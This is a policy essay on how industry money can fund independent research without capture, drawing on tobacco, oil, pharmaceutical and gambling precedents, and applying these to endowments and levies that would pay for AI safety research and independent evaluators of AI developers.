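A true endowment is permanent because trustees invest the capital and spend only the returns. A fixed multi-year sum is a total that a company must pay over a set period. It protects researchers until the period is nearly over, when they start hoping the company will renew it. A revocable pledge also covers several years, but the company can reduce or cancel it, so it protects researchers little more than an annual donation does. Announcements often don't make the difference clear. For example, ExxonMobil's $100 million for Stanford's energy project was mostly a revocable pledge.

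Committing the money in advance only prevents funders from refusing to renew it. Someone still has to choose the projects and decide what to publish, and in the tobacco industry's first research body, company lawyers often made those decisions.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

American cigarette companies founded the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, originally as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. They told the public that it would pay for independent research on whether the link was real. As Bero explains in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson later showed that the companies had set it up for public relations, to convince people that nobody had proved smoking harmful.

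The Council had a scientific advisory board of respected researchers, but many projects bypassed it. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the Council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which lawyers helped select, design and publicise. In 1978 Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote to the company's chairman that special projects were a way to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of leaked documents that Bero co-wrote, concluded that scientific merit "played little role" in the choice of outside projects.

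Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Between 1989 and 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects that its scientific board had reviewed, and 70 percent of these dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Its directors, who were tobacco executives, reviewed another $4 million of projects themselves. Almost two thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, the subject that could hurt sales.

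An endowment would not have made either body independent. If the companies had given the Council a permanent fund in 1954 but left their lawyers in charge of it, the lawyers could have kept choosing projects indefinitely.

In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had defrauded the public. Her ruling lists the special projects among the research that executives and lawyers directed together. She also found that "they suppressed research, they destroyed documents" (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, she banned the American companies from recreating such bodies.

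### The tobacco settlement

By then the Council no longer existed. In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states in the Master Settlement Agreement, which dissolved both research bodies. The companies promised not to make agreements with one another to suppress research on smoking and health. They also had to pay for a new charitable foundation that would campaign against youth smoking and fund research on it. This became the American Legacy Foundation, which was renamed Truth Initiative in 2015.

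The California Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement* gave the companies no say over the foundation's board. The national associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislatures each choose two of the eleven directors from their own members. Those six then choose the other five, who must have expertise in fields such as medicine, child psychology and public health. By contrast, car makers can veto candidates for the Health Effects Institute's board.

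The companies owed the foundation $25 million every March for ten years, starting in 1999, plus $1.45 billion for public education over the first five years. The payments did not depend on what the foundation said about tobacco. However, most of the education payments shrank if cigarette sales fell, so a successful campaign could slightly reduce the foundation's income.

From 2004 the companies in the settlement were to pay another $300 million a year for ever. According to R.J. Reynolds' *Master Settlement Agreement* (2024), each payment was due only if they had held at least 99.05 percent of the American cigarette market in the previous year. Their share fell below that as smaller manufacturers outside the settlement grew, and the large payments ended in 2003.

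The states had negotiated a much gentler rule for their own payments. Once the companies' market share had fallen two percentage points below its 1997 level, each further point could cut the states' payments by 3 percent. The foundation lost its whole payment at a single threshold. This was not a punishment for the foundation's findings, which have nothing to do with market share. But because an ordinary change in the market could cancel the payments, the promise of permanent funding gave the foundation little security.

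### Lorillard and the dog walker

The settlement also barred the foundation from lobbying and from using its education fund for any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company.

The foundation's main project is truth, an advertising campaign that tells teenagers how tobacco companies have behaved. In one radio advert, a dog walker phoned Lorillard and offered to sell the company his dogs' urine, because it contains urea, a chemical also found in cigarettes. In a television advert, young people took a lie detector to a tobacco company's headquarters, because the company had said nicotine was not addictive and later said it was.

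Lorillard claimed that the campaign broke the ban. The foundation asked a Delaware court to declare that it did not, and won in 2005. Lorillard appealed, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2006. The judges took vilification to mean an unfounded denunciation that is also abusive or slanderous. The adverts did not fit this definition, and Lorillard had not disputed their main facts.

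But the court also held that tobacco companies could sue the foundation for breaking the settlement's terms, and that an advert could violate the ban by attacking the industry as a whole, even if it named nobody. It let stand the lower court's finding that the foundation had gone too far with a web page that helped visitors send abusive emails to tobacco employees. The foundation was not penalised because it had removed the page and Lorillard had blocked the emails for less than $1,000.

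The case is good evidence of independence, because the foundation mocked one of its funders by name and beat it in court. But it had to defend its adverts before two courts, and a smaller organisation might have withdrawn them. An AI developer could present a similar clause in a gift agreement as an ordinary courtesy. A research institute should refuse it, because a report that a model is dangerous can easily look like an attack on the company that sells it.

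The campaign also seems to have worked. Between 1999 and 2002, the proportion of American school students who smoked fell from 25.3 to 18 percent. In a 2005 study in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas where students had more and less exposure to the adverts. They attributed about 22 percent of the fall, or roughly 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Comparing areas gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study, but one of the researchers, Cheryl Healton, ran the foundation.

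### Spending the capital

Truth Initiative saved part of the settlement money and now funds itself mainly from its investments, like an endowed foundation, but it is steadily using up its capital. Truth Initiative's *Financial Report* (2020) puts its net assets at $904 million in mid-2018. Its *Financial Report* (2025) puts them at $576 million in June 2025, including investments of $568 million. In the year to June 2025, its investments earned $59 million, but it spent $27.6 million more than its total income. At the average rate of decline since 2018, about $47 million a year, the money would last roughly another 12 years.

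Truth Initiative spends most of its money on campaigns. In that year it spent $63.7 million on advertising and public education, about 60 percent of its total spending, and $8.6 million on its research institute. It is therefore a better precedent for using companies' money to criticise them than for organising research. Its assets of $576 million could still support a research institute of that size indefinitely, since even 4 percent of them is $23 million.

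Oklahoma protected its capital much more strictly. The settlement requires tobacco companies to make annual payments to the states, and in 2000 Oklahomans voted to put most of their state's share into a constitutionally protected endowment. The Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust (TSET) can spend only the earnings. In December 2025 it announced nearly $150 million in grants for medical care, clinical research, healthy food and other projects. The trust credits its programmes with helping to halve adult smoking in the state, though smoking has also fallen in the rest of the country.

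Constitutional protection matters because governments can divert the money too. According to a 2017 summary by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, states and territories had received more than $112 billion from the settlement by 2016, and the agreement put no restrictions on how they spent it. A law that sends AI companies' money into a research endowment would need similar protection, or a later legislature could use the money to fill a budget gap.

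### Philip Morris International's pledge

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in September 2017 with a promise of about $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in total, from Philip Morris International, its only funder. The company sells Marlboro outside the United States and makes IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. The foundation paid for research on ending smoking, including ways to move smokers to less harmful products, so the company could gain from the research agenda without interfering in any study.

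Public health organisations largely rejected the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The World Health Organization urged governments not to work with it, and the deans of 17 North American public health schools pledged to refuse its money. In its first year, the foundation spent more on public relations than on science. Legg (2023), in *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's rebrand is imminent*, called it an industry-influenced "scientific lobby group", based on her research group's studies of the foundation's scientific activities.

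In 2020 the company and the foundation changed the pledge to $35 million a year from 2022 to 2029. In September 2023 they ended it with a final payment of $122.5 million, on top of $17.5 million paid that July, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. Asian Trader calculated that the final payment equalled about three and a half years of the pledge. Keeping the pledge from 2024 to 2029 would have cost the company $210 million.

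Cliff Douglas, the foundation's new chief executive and a long-time campaigner against smoking, said it would take no more money from the nicotine industry. He said he had made Philip Morris International "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away", according to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024). The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees* reports that it put most of the remaining Philip Morris money into American corporate bonds and government debt that year. The company can no longer punish the foundation by refusing to renew its funding, and the foundation's income no longer depends on tobacco sales.

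The foundation's critics did not change their minds. Expose Tobacco's *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025) argued that the foundation still promoted the industry's interests, and noted that its chief executive had suddenly left. These critics are not independent of one another, since Legg's research group at the University of Bath runs Tobacco Tactics and is a partner in the campaign behind Expose Tobacco. But their objection is reasonable, because the foundation had spent six years choosing subjects and grantees while relying on one company, and a final payment does not undo those choices. The foundation would have had a better chance of winning researchers' trust if the company had given up the money in 2017 to a board it had not helped create.

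### BP and the Gulf of Mexico

In May 2010, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the Deepwater Horizon spill, while oil was still pouring from its well into the Gulf of Mexico. It chose Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation, to lead the panel that would award the money. The governors of the Gulf states also wanted a say, and the White House supported them. BP paid for some quick grants in 2010, but the two sides did not sign the main agreement until March 2011, by which time scientists had lost many chances to study fresh oil.

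Under that agreement, BP appointed ten of the 20 board members of the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative, and an alliance of the five Gulf states appointed the other ten. The board held open competitions and had outside scientists review the proposals. Researchers did not need BP's permission to publish, and they had to make their data public.

BP had a lot to lose from this research, since it faced fines and claims for environmental damage and had used about 1.8 million gallons of chemical dispersants to break up the oil. In a 2015 study funded by the initiative, Sara Kleindienst, Samantha Joye and colleagues reported that dispersants can suppress the microbes that naturally consume oil. BP kept paying, and the programme ran until 2020 as planned.

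BP cut funding to its university partners at Berkeley and Illinois in 2014 because their contract allowed it to. It kept its promise to fund the Gulf programme despite the same fall in oil prices and its own weak finances. BP had made that promise in public, to governments that were suing it, and breaking it would probably have cost more than it saved. A fixed sum is therefore safest when someone with power over the company is watching the payments.

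The programme's agenda was narrow for its budget. Its five themes covered where the oil went, how it broke down, its effects on the environment and people's health, and better technology for responding to spills. None covered how to prevent a well from blowing out. BP's appointees made up half of the board, so they could block a decision by voting together, though there is no sign that they did.

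A second research fund came from the criminal cases over the spill. BP and Transocean, which owned the drilling rig, had to give the National Academy of Sciences a total of $500 million for a 30-year programme on offshore safety, health and the environment. This money did cover accident prevention. The academy had no reason to hope for further payments.

### The cost of permanence

The Gulf initiative spent an average of $50 million a year, which would also be a substantial budget for an AI safety institute. To keep that up permanently, an endowment needs capital equal to the annual budget divided by the share of the capital that it spends each year:

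- at 5 percent, $50 million ÷ 0.05 = $1 billion
- at 4 percent, $50 million ÷ 0.04 = $1.25 billion

A donor could therefore make a ten-year programme permanent for two to two and a half times the money. The lower spending rate is safer because the capital has to grow with prices. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, an endowment that spends 4 percent must earn about 7 percent to keep its value. Salaries for AI researchers may well rise faster than prices, and a budget that only kept pace with prices would then pay for fewer people every year.

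By this measure, Truth Initiative would need at least $2.1 billion, nearly four times what it has, to keep spending $107 million a year. The final payment from Philip Morris International would support only $5 million to $6 million a year. Both recipients are spending down a fixed sum. This is sensible if the problem is urgent, as many people would say AI safety is, but the recipients' staff will eventually have to look for new donors.

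For a leading AI developer, $1.25 billion is affordable. It is less than a tenth of one percent of Anthropic's valuation at its listing.

The best argument against a permanent endowment is that nobody can force the institute to do useful work. The Health Effects Institute has to keep its research relevant because its sponsors can leave. An endowed institute could spend decades on questions that no longer matter, especially in a field that changes as quickly as AI. The donor could also write its preferred agenda permanently into the founding documents, so its best chance to influence the institute is in the months before it hands over the money. The documents could instead state a broad purpose and require outside experts to review the institute every five years. These experts could replace the trustees but not return the money.

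### Endowments held in the donor's shares

Most AI wealth is in shares, so a developer may well offer an endowment in its own stock. Stock costs the company less than cash, but it gives the institute a financial stake in the company it is supposed to study.

Suppose a developer gives an institute $1.25 billion of its shares, and the institute then reports a flaw so serious that the share price drops by 10 percent. The endowment loses $125 million. At a payout of 4 percent, the institute's annual budget falls from $50 million to $45 million without any action by the company. If the institute had kept only 2 percent of its endowment in those shares, the endowment would have lost $2.5 million and the annual budget would have fallen by $100,000.

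Trustees would foresee this before they published. They also have a duty to look after the charity's assets, so a cautious trustee could feel obliged to ask for a delay. If share prices collapsed across the industry, perhaps after an accident, the institute would lose much of its budget when the public most needed its work.

The OpenAI Foundation already faces this conflict. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. A 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion, more than the endowment in the example. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so the people responsible for its safety research grants may also be responsible for OpenAI's products.

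Even so, the foundation has helped fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, which criticised ChatGPT for Teens. But that product is a small part of OpenAI's business. Funding a group whose findings could delay the company's next frontier model would be a much harder test of the foundation's willingness to support critics.

Selling the shares would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also weaken the foundation's control over OpenAI. The foundation's supporters can argue that this control does more for safety than any research grant, because a board, unlike a researcher, can stop a release. If they are right, the foundation should keep its shares, and someone else should choose which safety research to fund.

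The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, diversified instead. It inherited a whole drug company in 1936, began selling shares in it in 1986 and sold most of what remained to a rival, Glaxo, in 1995. Its income now comes from a broad range of investments worth more than £30 billion, so its research spending doesn't depend on any single drug maker's share price. But its income depended largely on one company for 50 years, and AI safety researchers can't wait that long for a fund to diversify.

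The OpenAI Foundation could keep control of the company and still pay for an independent institute. At the October 2025 valuation, $1.25 billion was less than 1 percent of the foundation's stake. It could give shares worth that much to separate trustees and require an outside manager to sell them in equal monthly amounts until none are left. A fixed timetable would keep the trustees from delaying a report until they had sold at a good price. The institute would also need a few years' budget in cash at the start, so that its first unwelcome finding did not reduce the money it was waiting to receive.

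## Statutory levies that pay for research

A statutory levy requires every company in the industry to pay for research, whatever the researchers publish. An endowment protects researchers if a donor later changes its mind, but a company that expects bad findings can decline to give in the first place.

Pooling and matching reduce the pressure on researchers to please funders in order to have their funding renewed, mainly by reducing any one funder's share of the budget. Under a levy, industry may still pay for everything, but an unwelcome result should hardly affect whether funding is renewed, because no company can opt out. That protection fails if the industry can get the law changed or if it runs the body that spends the money.

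### The parts of a levy

A levy has six parts: who pays, the base, the rate, who collects the money, who spends it, and what stops anyone from diverting it. The base is what the levy is charged on, such as sales or packs of cigarettes, and the rate is the amount charged per unit.

| Levy | Who pays | Base and rate | Who collects | Who spends | Guard against diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US beef checkoff | Sellers of cattle | $1 a head | Mostly state beef councils | Boards of cattle producers | Federal law limits the purposes |
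| California tobacco tax of 1988 | Cigarette distributors | 25 cents a pack, with 5 percent of the revenue for research | State tax office | University of California (research share) | Changes need four fifths of the legislature |
| Italian medicines charge | Drug companies | 5 percent of promotional spending | Medicines agency | Medicines agency | National law lists the purposes |
| British gambling levy | Licensed gambling operators | Mostly 0.1 to 1.1 percent of gross gambling yield | Gambling Commission | Public research and health bodies | The Gambling Act limits the purposes |

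Companies tend to argue about a levy's base and rate, because these determine the bill. The independence of the research depends more on who spends the money and what protects it. American farm levies show that payers can have some control over a compulsory charge.

### Farmers who pay and decide

American farmers pay compulsory levies, known as checkoffs, on more than 20 products, including beef, milk, eggs and soybeans. Producers wanted them because beef advertising funded by voluntary contributions also helps ranchers who don't contribute.

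Under the Beef Promotion and Research Act of 1985, ranchers must pay a levy even if they think the promotion campaign it funds is a waste of money. But the national board that oversees the spending is made up of cattle producers and importers, nominated by farm organisations and appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture. The Act also limits research to subjects such as nutrition, food science, new products and whether the advertising works, so a study of how to reduce beef consumption would be unlikely to get funding.

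The Department of Agriculture supervises the boards and approves their budgets and advertisements. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court relied on this supervision when it ruled that the beef advertisements were the government's own speech, so ranchers who disagreed with them could not refuse to pay on free-speech grounds. Although the government has the final say, the programme's purpose is to sell more beef.

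Much of the egg industry's research money comes from its checkoff, and studies of eggs suggest that industry funding can skew the conclusions researchers draw. *Industry Funding and Cholesterol Research* (Barnard et al., 2019) reviewed studies of how eggs affect blood cholesterol. The conclusions did not match the results in 49 percent of the industry-funded trials, compared with 13 percent of the others. Barnard runs a group that promotes vegan diets, so he has a stake in the question too, but the finding resembles the mismatch between results and conclusions that Lundh and colleagues found in drug trials.

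A levy on AI developers would have the same weakness if the Frontier Model Forum spent the proceeds. The developers would still jointly choose the research questions and the researchers, even though none of them could opt out of paying.

### California's cigarette tax

California funds tobacco research through a cigarette tax, and tobacco companies have no part in the research program's decisions. In 1988 the state's voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes, after tobacco companies had spent more than $20 million campaigning against it. Five percent of the revenue went to research on tobacco and the diseases it causes. The University of California runs the Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program and awards its grants through peer review. Smokers pay much of the tax through higher prices.

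California was short of money in the early 1990s, and its legislature moved some of the revenue for research and anti-smoking education into medical care for the poor. Doctors' groups wanted the money for patients, and tobacco companies preferred almost any use of it to more advertisements against smoking. The companies could therefore support the transfers without arguing against research.

The legislature could amend Proposition 99 only by a four-fifths vote and only in ways that served its purposes. The campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights sued, and in 1996 a state appeals court ruled that the legislature had broken these limits. The protection worked, but only after several years and because a group outside government sued. A levy's founding law could give researchers or charities an explicit right to sue over diverted money.

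A cigarette tax also raises less as people stop smoking. The programme's income shrank until voters raised the tax by $2 a pack in 2016 and gave the programme a share of the increase. This is tolerable for tobacco research, since the need for it may also fall as smoking declines. Such a tax would be a poor way to fund research on a danger that can grow while the taxed activity shrinks.

### Italy's charge on drug marketing

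Italy charges drug companies 5 percent of their annual spending on promoting their products. The Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), the national drug regulator, spends part of the money on research, and the law reserves other parts for purposes such as buying medicines for rare diseases. The charge comes from Decree-Law 269 of 2003, which became Law 326 and which AIFA (2018) cites as the basis for its research funding. Charging companies for promotion makes sense because they use it to give doctors a favourable account of their drugs, and the charge helps pay for a less partial account.

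Only non-commercial studies qualify under the rules in AIFA's *Independent clinical research*. They can compare rival medicines, test drugs for rare diseases, examine safety or look for better ways to use existing treatments. Between 2005 and 2007, the agency's first three calls funded 151 studies for about €78 million, or roughly half a million euros each.

Companies had good reason to avoid many of these studies. In an article reposted by Fedaiisf (2008), a federation of Italian drug representatives, AIFA's research manager Giuseppe Traversa gave the example of a trial that tested nine weeks of a cancer drug instead of 52. If the shorter course had worked as well, sales would have fallen sharply. The trial, ShortHER, failed to show that the shorter course worked as well, so the company's preferred treatment stayed in place.

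In *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016) followed up 62 rare-disease projects from the first three calls. By November 2015, researchers had published results from 39 of them (63 percent), with a median time from contract to publication of 74 months. After allowing for the shorter follow-up of later projects, the estimated chance of publication within about nine years was 77 percent. For comparison, they cite a study of 894 trials approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, of which 59 percent had been published in full after a median of almost 12 years.

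The 23 unpublished projects included trials that were still running and others that had stopped early for undisclosed reasons. AIFA's contracts limited the waste. Researchers had to publish their findings, received the money in stages as they reached agreed milestones, and had to return any uncommitted money if a study ended early.

Of the 39 published studies, four had findings that might transform treatment, 12 others reached firm conclusions, and the remaining 23 had encouraging results that needed confirmation. Six of the 12 with firm conclusions found that a treatment already in use did not work as hoped. A company has little reason to look for such results about a drug that doctors already prescribe.

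One of the four concerned haemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot properly. Researchers randomly gave 251 patients a clotting protein called factor VIII, either extracted from donated blood plasma or made by genetic engineering. Patients given the engineered kind developed antibodies against the treatment at 1.87 times the rate of those given the plasma kind. Italy was spending about €200 million a year on factor VIII, 80 percent of it on the engineered kind, and the plasma kind cost at least 30 percent less. A complete switch to the plasma kind would save about €48 million a year (200 × 0.80 × 0.30). Doctors won't switch every patient, but even a third of that saving would exceed the €13.7 million that AIFA had approved for rare-disease studies.

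Traversa was judging a programme he had helped to run, though anyone can check the list of publications. AIFA also has an interest in the results, because it negotiates drug prices for the health service and benefits when a cheaper medicine does well. Random assignment makes it hard for that interest to affect a trial's results, but it could affect which trials the agency funds. A levy can therefore replace a company's bias in choosing what to study with a government's.

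The programme's main weakness has been irregular funding. After three calls in three years, AIFA dropped the rare-disease section and held further calls only in 2008, 2010 and 2012. It did not complete the 2012 call until March 2016, when the programme was on hold. Traversa and colleagues partly blame scepticism about independent research, and suspect that officials lost patience because the studies took so long to produce results.

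The law still required companies to pay. Another article on Fedaiisf's website asked what had happened to the money that arrived after 2009, and reported that AIFA would say only that the news on its website was up to date. AIFA's *Call 2017 for Independent Research into Medicinal Products* (2017) brought rare diseases back into the programme, and another call followed in 2018. In 2025 the agency held two calls, one on rare diseases and one, worth €20 million, on antibiotic resistance and precision medicine. The second, which AIFA (2025) announced in September, drew 107 proposals (AIFA, 2025). Researchers were clearly still interested despite the gaps, but a team can't plan its staffing around calls that may be years apart. A levy law should set a deadline for spending the money as well as for paying it.

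### Britain's gambling levy

Britain's gambling levy began in April 2025 and replaced the donations that had supported GambleAware. Most operators pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus what they win back. The government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, sets the rate at 1.1 percent for online operators, 0.5 percent for casinos and betting shops, 0.2 percent for bingo halls and adult arcades, and 0.1 percent for family arcades and pools betting. The National Lottery is exempt.

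An online bookmaker that takes £1 billion in bets and pays out £900 million has a yield of £100 million and owes £1.1 million. A chain of betting shops with the same yield owes £500,000. The charge applies before costs, so each owes the same amount even if it makes a loss.

Britain's gambling levy was expected to raise £90 million to £100 million a year, but it raised just under £120 million in its first year. Murray (2025), a minister in the culture department, told Parliament that half would go to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. UKRI puts its budget for this work at £20 million to £25 million a year from 2025 to 2030. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, has another £2.8 million for its own studies in 2026–27.

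Gambling companies have no vote on how UKRI spends the money, and the agency has already funded research on subjects they might prefer it not to study. Its first projects include reviews of gambling advertising restrictions and sports sponsorship, and a partnership on how local councils could use licensing to reduce harm. It has also paid for reviews on sleep, neurodivergence and relapse, which focus more on the gambler than the product. This mix shows no obvious sign of the industry's preferences.

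Researchers' freedom to use the levy money is more secure than the money itself. The Gambling Act restricts the levy to gambling-related purposes, but the government decides how to divide it among research, prevention and treatment, and will review the whole system after five years. The culture department directs the levy and is also responsible for the gambling industry. The LabourList opinion article *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) accused the department of siding with industry lobbyists against higher gambling taxes. A company that dislikes the research can't withhold its payment, but it can lobby the department that reviews the levy.

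### The argument over industry partners

UKRI upset some of the levy's strongest supporters before it had funded any research. In June 2025 it invited bids for a research centre worth up to £10 million, in a call that described partnerships with organisations outside universities, including "industry", as essential. A companion call, *Gambling harms research and innovation partnerships*, described project co-leads from industry as "eligible and encouraged".

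Will Prochaska, who had complained about GambleAware to the Charity Commission, said the centre's research themes and original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry". He objected that the themes focused on the characteristics of gamblers, a topic companies had always been comfortable funding. UKRI had updated the call seven times by August, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025).

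The agency clarified that "industry" meant businesses of any kind, and that no bidder had to work with a gambling company. UKRI barred companies that pay the levy from hosting the centre or receiving any of its money. Researchers could deal with these companies only with UKRI's prior approval, for a limited time and a specific purpose, such as obtaining data that nobody else had. The companies could not fund the work directly or co-author it. The agency also expanded the list of themes to include operators' practices and product design.

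Prochaska welcomed the clarification but pointed out that researchers could still work with organisations that gambling companies fund. UKRI (2025) defended this in its guidance to applicants. It did not think it fair to exclude organisations for having taken gambling companies' money, because there had been little other money for research on gambling harm before the levy. The guidance said only that UKRI "would not expect" individual researchers to hold gambling companies' money and levy money at the same time, but a later UKRI call, *Video games and gambling-related harms*, forbids them from doing so.

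Some academics wanted a longer separation. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, said good practice in comparable fields was to make researchers wait five years after taking industry money. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that he could think of hardly any gambling researchers GambleAware had never funded. He also knew good psychologists who had avoided the subject because they feared for their reputations, and he hoped public money would attract them.

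McAlaney is right that a five-year ban would have left the programme with few experienced applicants. But without a ban, experienced researchers may bring assumptions they learned under the old system. UKRI's requirement that the centre train doctoral students is a better remedy, though slow, because those students can build careers without industry money.

The centre opened in May 2026 as the Gambling Harms Research UK Evidence Centre. The universities of Glasgow, Sheffield and Swansea run it with King's College London, and Heather Wardle of Glasgow directs it. The University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre* (2026) calls it Britain's first gambling harms research centre free of industry involvement. It coordinates 19 partnerships that can compete for larger grants of up to £5 million. Because the centre helps them prepare their bids, UKRI has excluded it from the final decisions.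 In September 2026 UKRI also opened an £18 million competition for projects of up to three years (UKRI, *Gambling harms research grants*).

These rules are stricter than most in the university oil contracts, but the centre is only months old. It has not yet published a major finding that would cost gambling companies a lot of money, so nobody knows how the companies or the government would respond to one.

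### What the changeover cost

The levy had a harder start in prevention and treatment, where a gap in funding can force a service to close. Vixio's *GambleAware’s Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* reported that when GambleAware announced its closure, the gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, called a smooth transition "an absolute priority". But the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, which awards England's prevention money, told charities whether their applications had succeeded only 13 days before the new funding began, according to Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*.

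The Gambling Lived Experience Network, a charity that speaks for people harmed by gambling, called it "needlessly reckless" to make established services compete for funding during the changeover. The network wanted existing funding to stay in place until the new system was running (SBC News, 2026). It warned that many of the charities were small and had no other income, so officials might lose services they later found they needed.

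The culture department (DCMS) acknowledged that tight timetables had created a risk of a funding gap, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m*. But its emergency grants lasted only from April to June 2026. Under DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund application guidance*, charities had to prove that their application for levy money had failed, and those awarded even part of what they needed were ineligible.

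Larger charities could cope better. GamCare, which runs the national gambling helpline, had built up a £16 million buffer to protect its services during the transition, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). It also won just over £4 million for prevention, the largest award. A small charity that had spent its donations as they arrived had no such reserve. An abrupt change of funder can therefore favour organisations that did well under the old system, which is a problem if the purpose is to make a fresh start.

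Gamban's experience suggests that some of the disruption was avoidable. In the spring the prevention office awarded £1.12 million to BetBlocker, a free service for blocking gambling websites, but nothing to Gamban, which makes similar software and had just closed TalkBankStop (SBC News, 2026). On 6 November the office added seven organisations to its list, including Gamban (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Gamban's provisional award was £2.71 million over two years, out of £39.7 million for 40 organisations (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

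Companies had to pay their first levy bills by October 2025, six months before GambleAware closed, and the levy raised more than expected. The government could have used some of the surplus to fund every established service for another year while the new bodies held their first competitions.

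## Designing a levy on AI developers

New York will soon make the largest AI developers pay a charge, but the money will go to the officials who administer the state's AI safety law. Several bills in the US Congress would raise far more from AI companies and spend it on workers, housing or payments to taxpayers. A proposal from November 2026 is more like the levies on gambling and medicines, because companies would have to pay into a fund that awards some research grants.

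### Fees in AI safety laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Together, these developers must also pay the whole cost of the state office that administers the law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides this cost into "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to.

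A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York without paying the charge, so it will be hard to avoid. But the charge covers only the cost of administering the law, so the office probably could not use it to pay a university to study why models deceive people.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, has an even narrower fee, which would only pay for a register of large developers. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also bear the cost of hiring an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is a licensed group of experts that checks whether a company is controlling catastrophic risks.

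The bill does more to protect the publication of findings than the selection or renewal of the IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days. The government could order another assessment to check the findings. But the developer would choose and pay its own IVO, so it could hire a different one after a critical report.

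### A fund that chooses the assessors

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should pay for assessments without choosing who does them. It compares today's arrangements to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

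Under one proposal, an oversight body would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a fund administrator would collect fees from companies, assign an IVO to each assessment and pay it. The administrator would sit inside the oversight body but have separate governance, in which companies and IVOs would have no role. A public body would approve the administrator's fees and budget, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

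Companies would pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their models required. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee whose members served fixed terms would first check each bidder's expertise and security, then compare prices only among those that qualified. A company could object to an IVO with a documented conflict of interest or without the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. IVOs would be paid as they completed each stage of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not reward IVOs for them.

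The fund would have five accounts:

- assessments of companies' AI systems
- a reserve for repeating assessments and responding to incidents, which neither the companies nor the original assessors could block
- open grants for shared testing methods, training and new assessors
- public reports on the combined findings
- administration and oversight.

Only the third account would clearly pay for independent research, though the reserve could fund useful replications. Kalkar and colleagues do not propose how to divide the money. Assessments have deadlines that research usually lacks, so the grants could easily get only what is left over. A law could set a minimum share for the grants, as the British government has done by allocating 20 percent of the gambling levy to research. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would benefit from guaranteed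 funding.

Proposals for a levy borrow from several existing arrangements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, is funded by compulsory fees from those companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to pay for an outside expert's review. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is a weaker precedent because it needs further payments from Meta to continue. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years.

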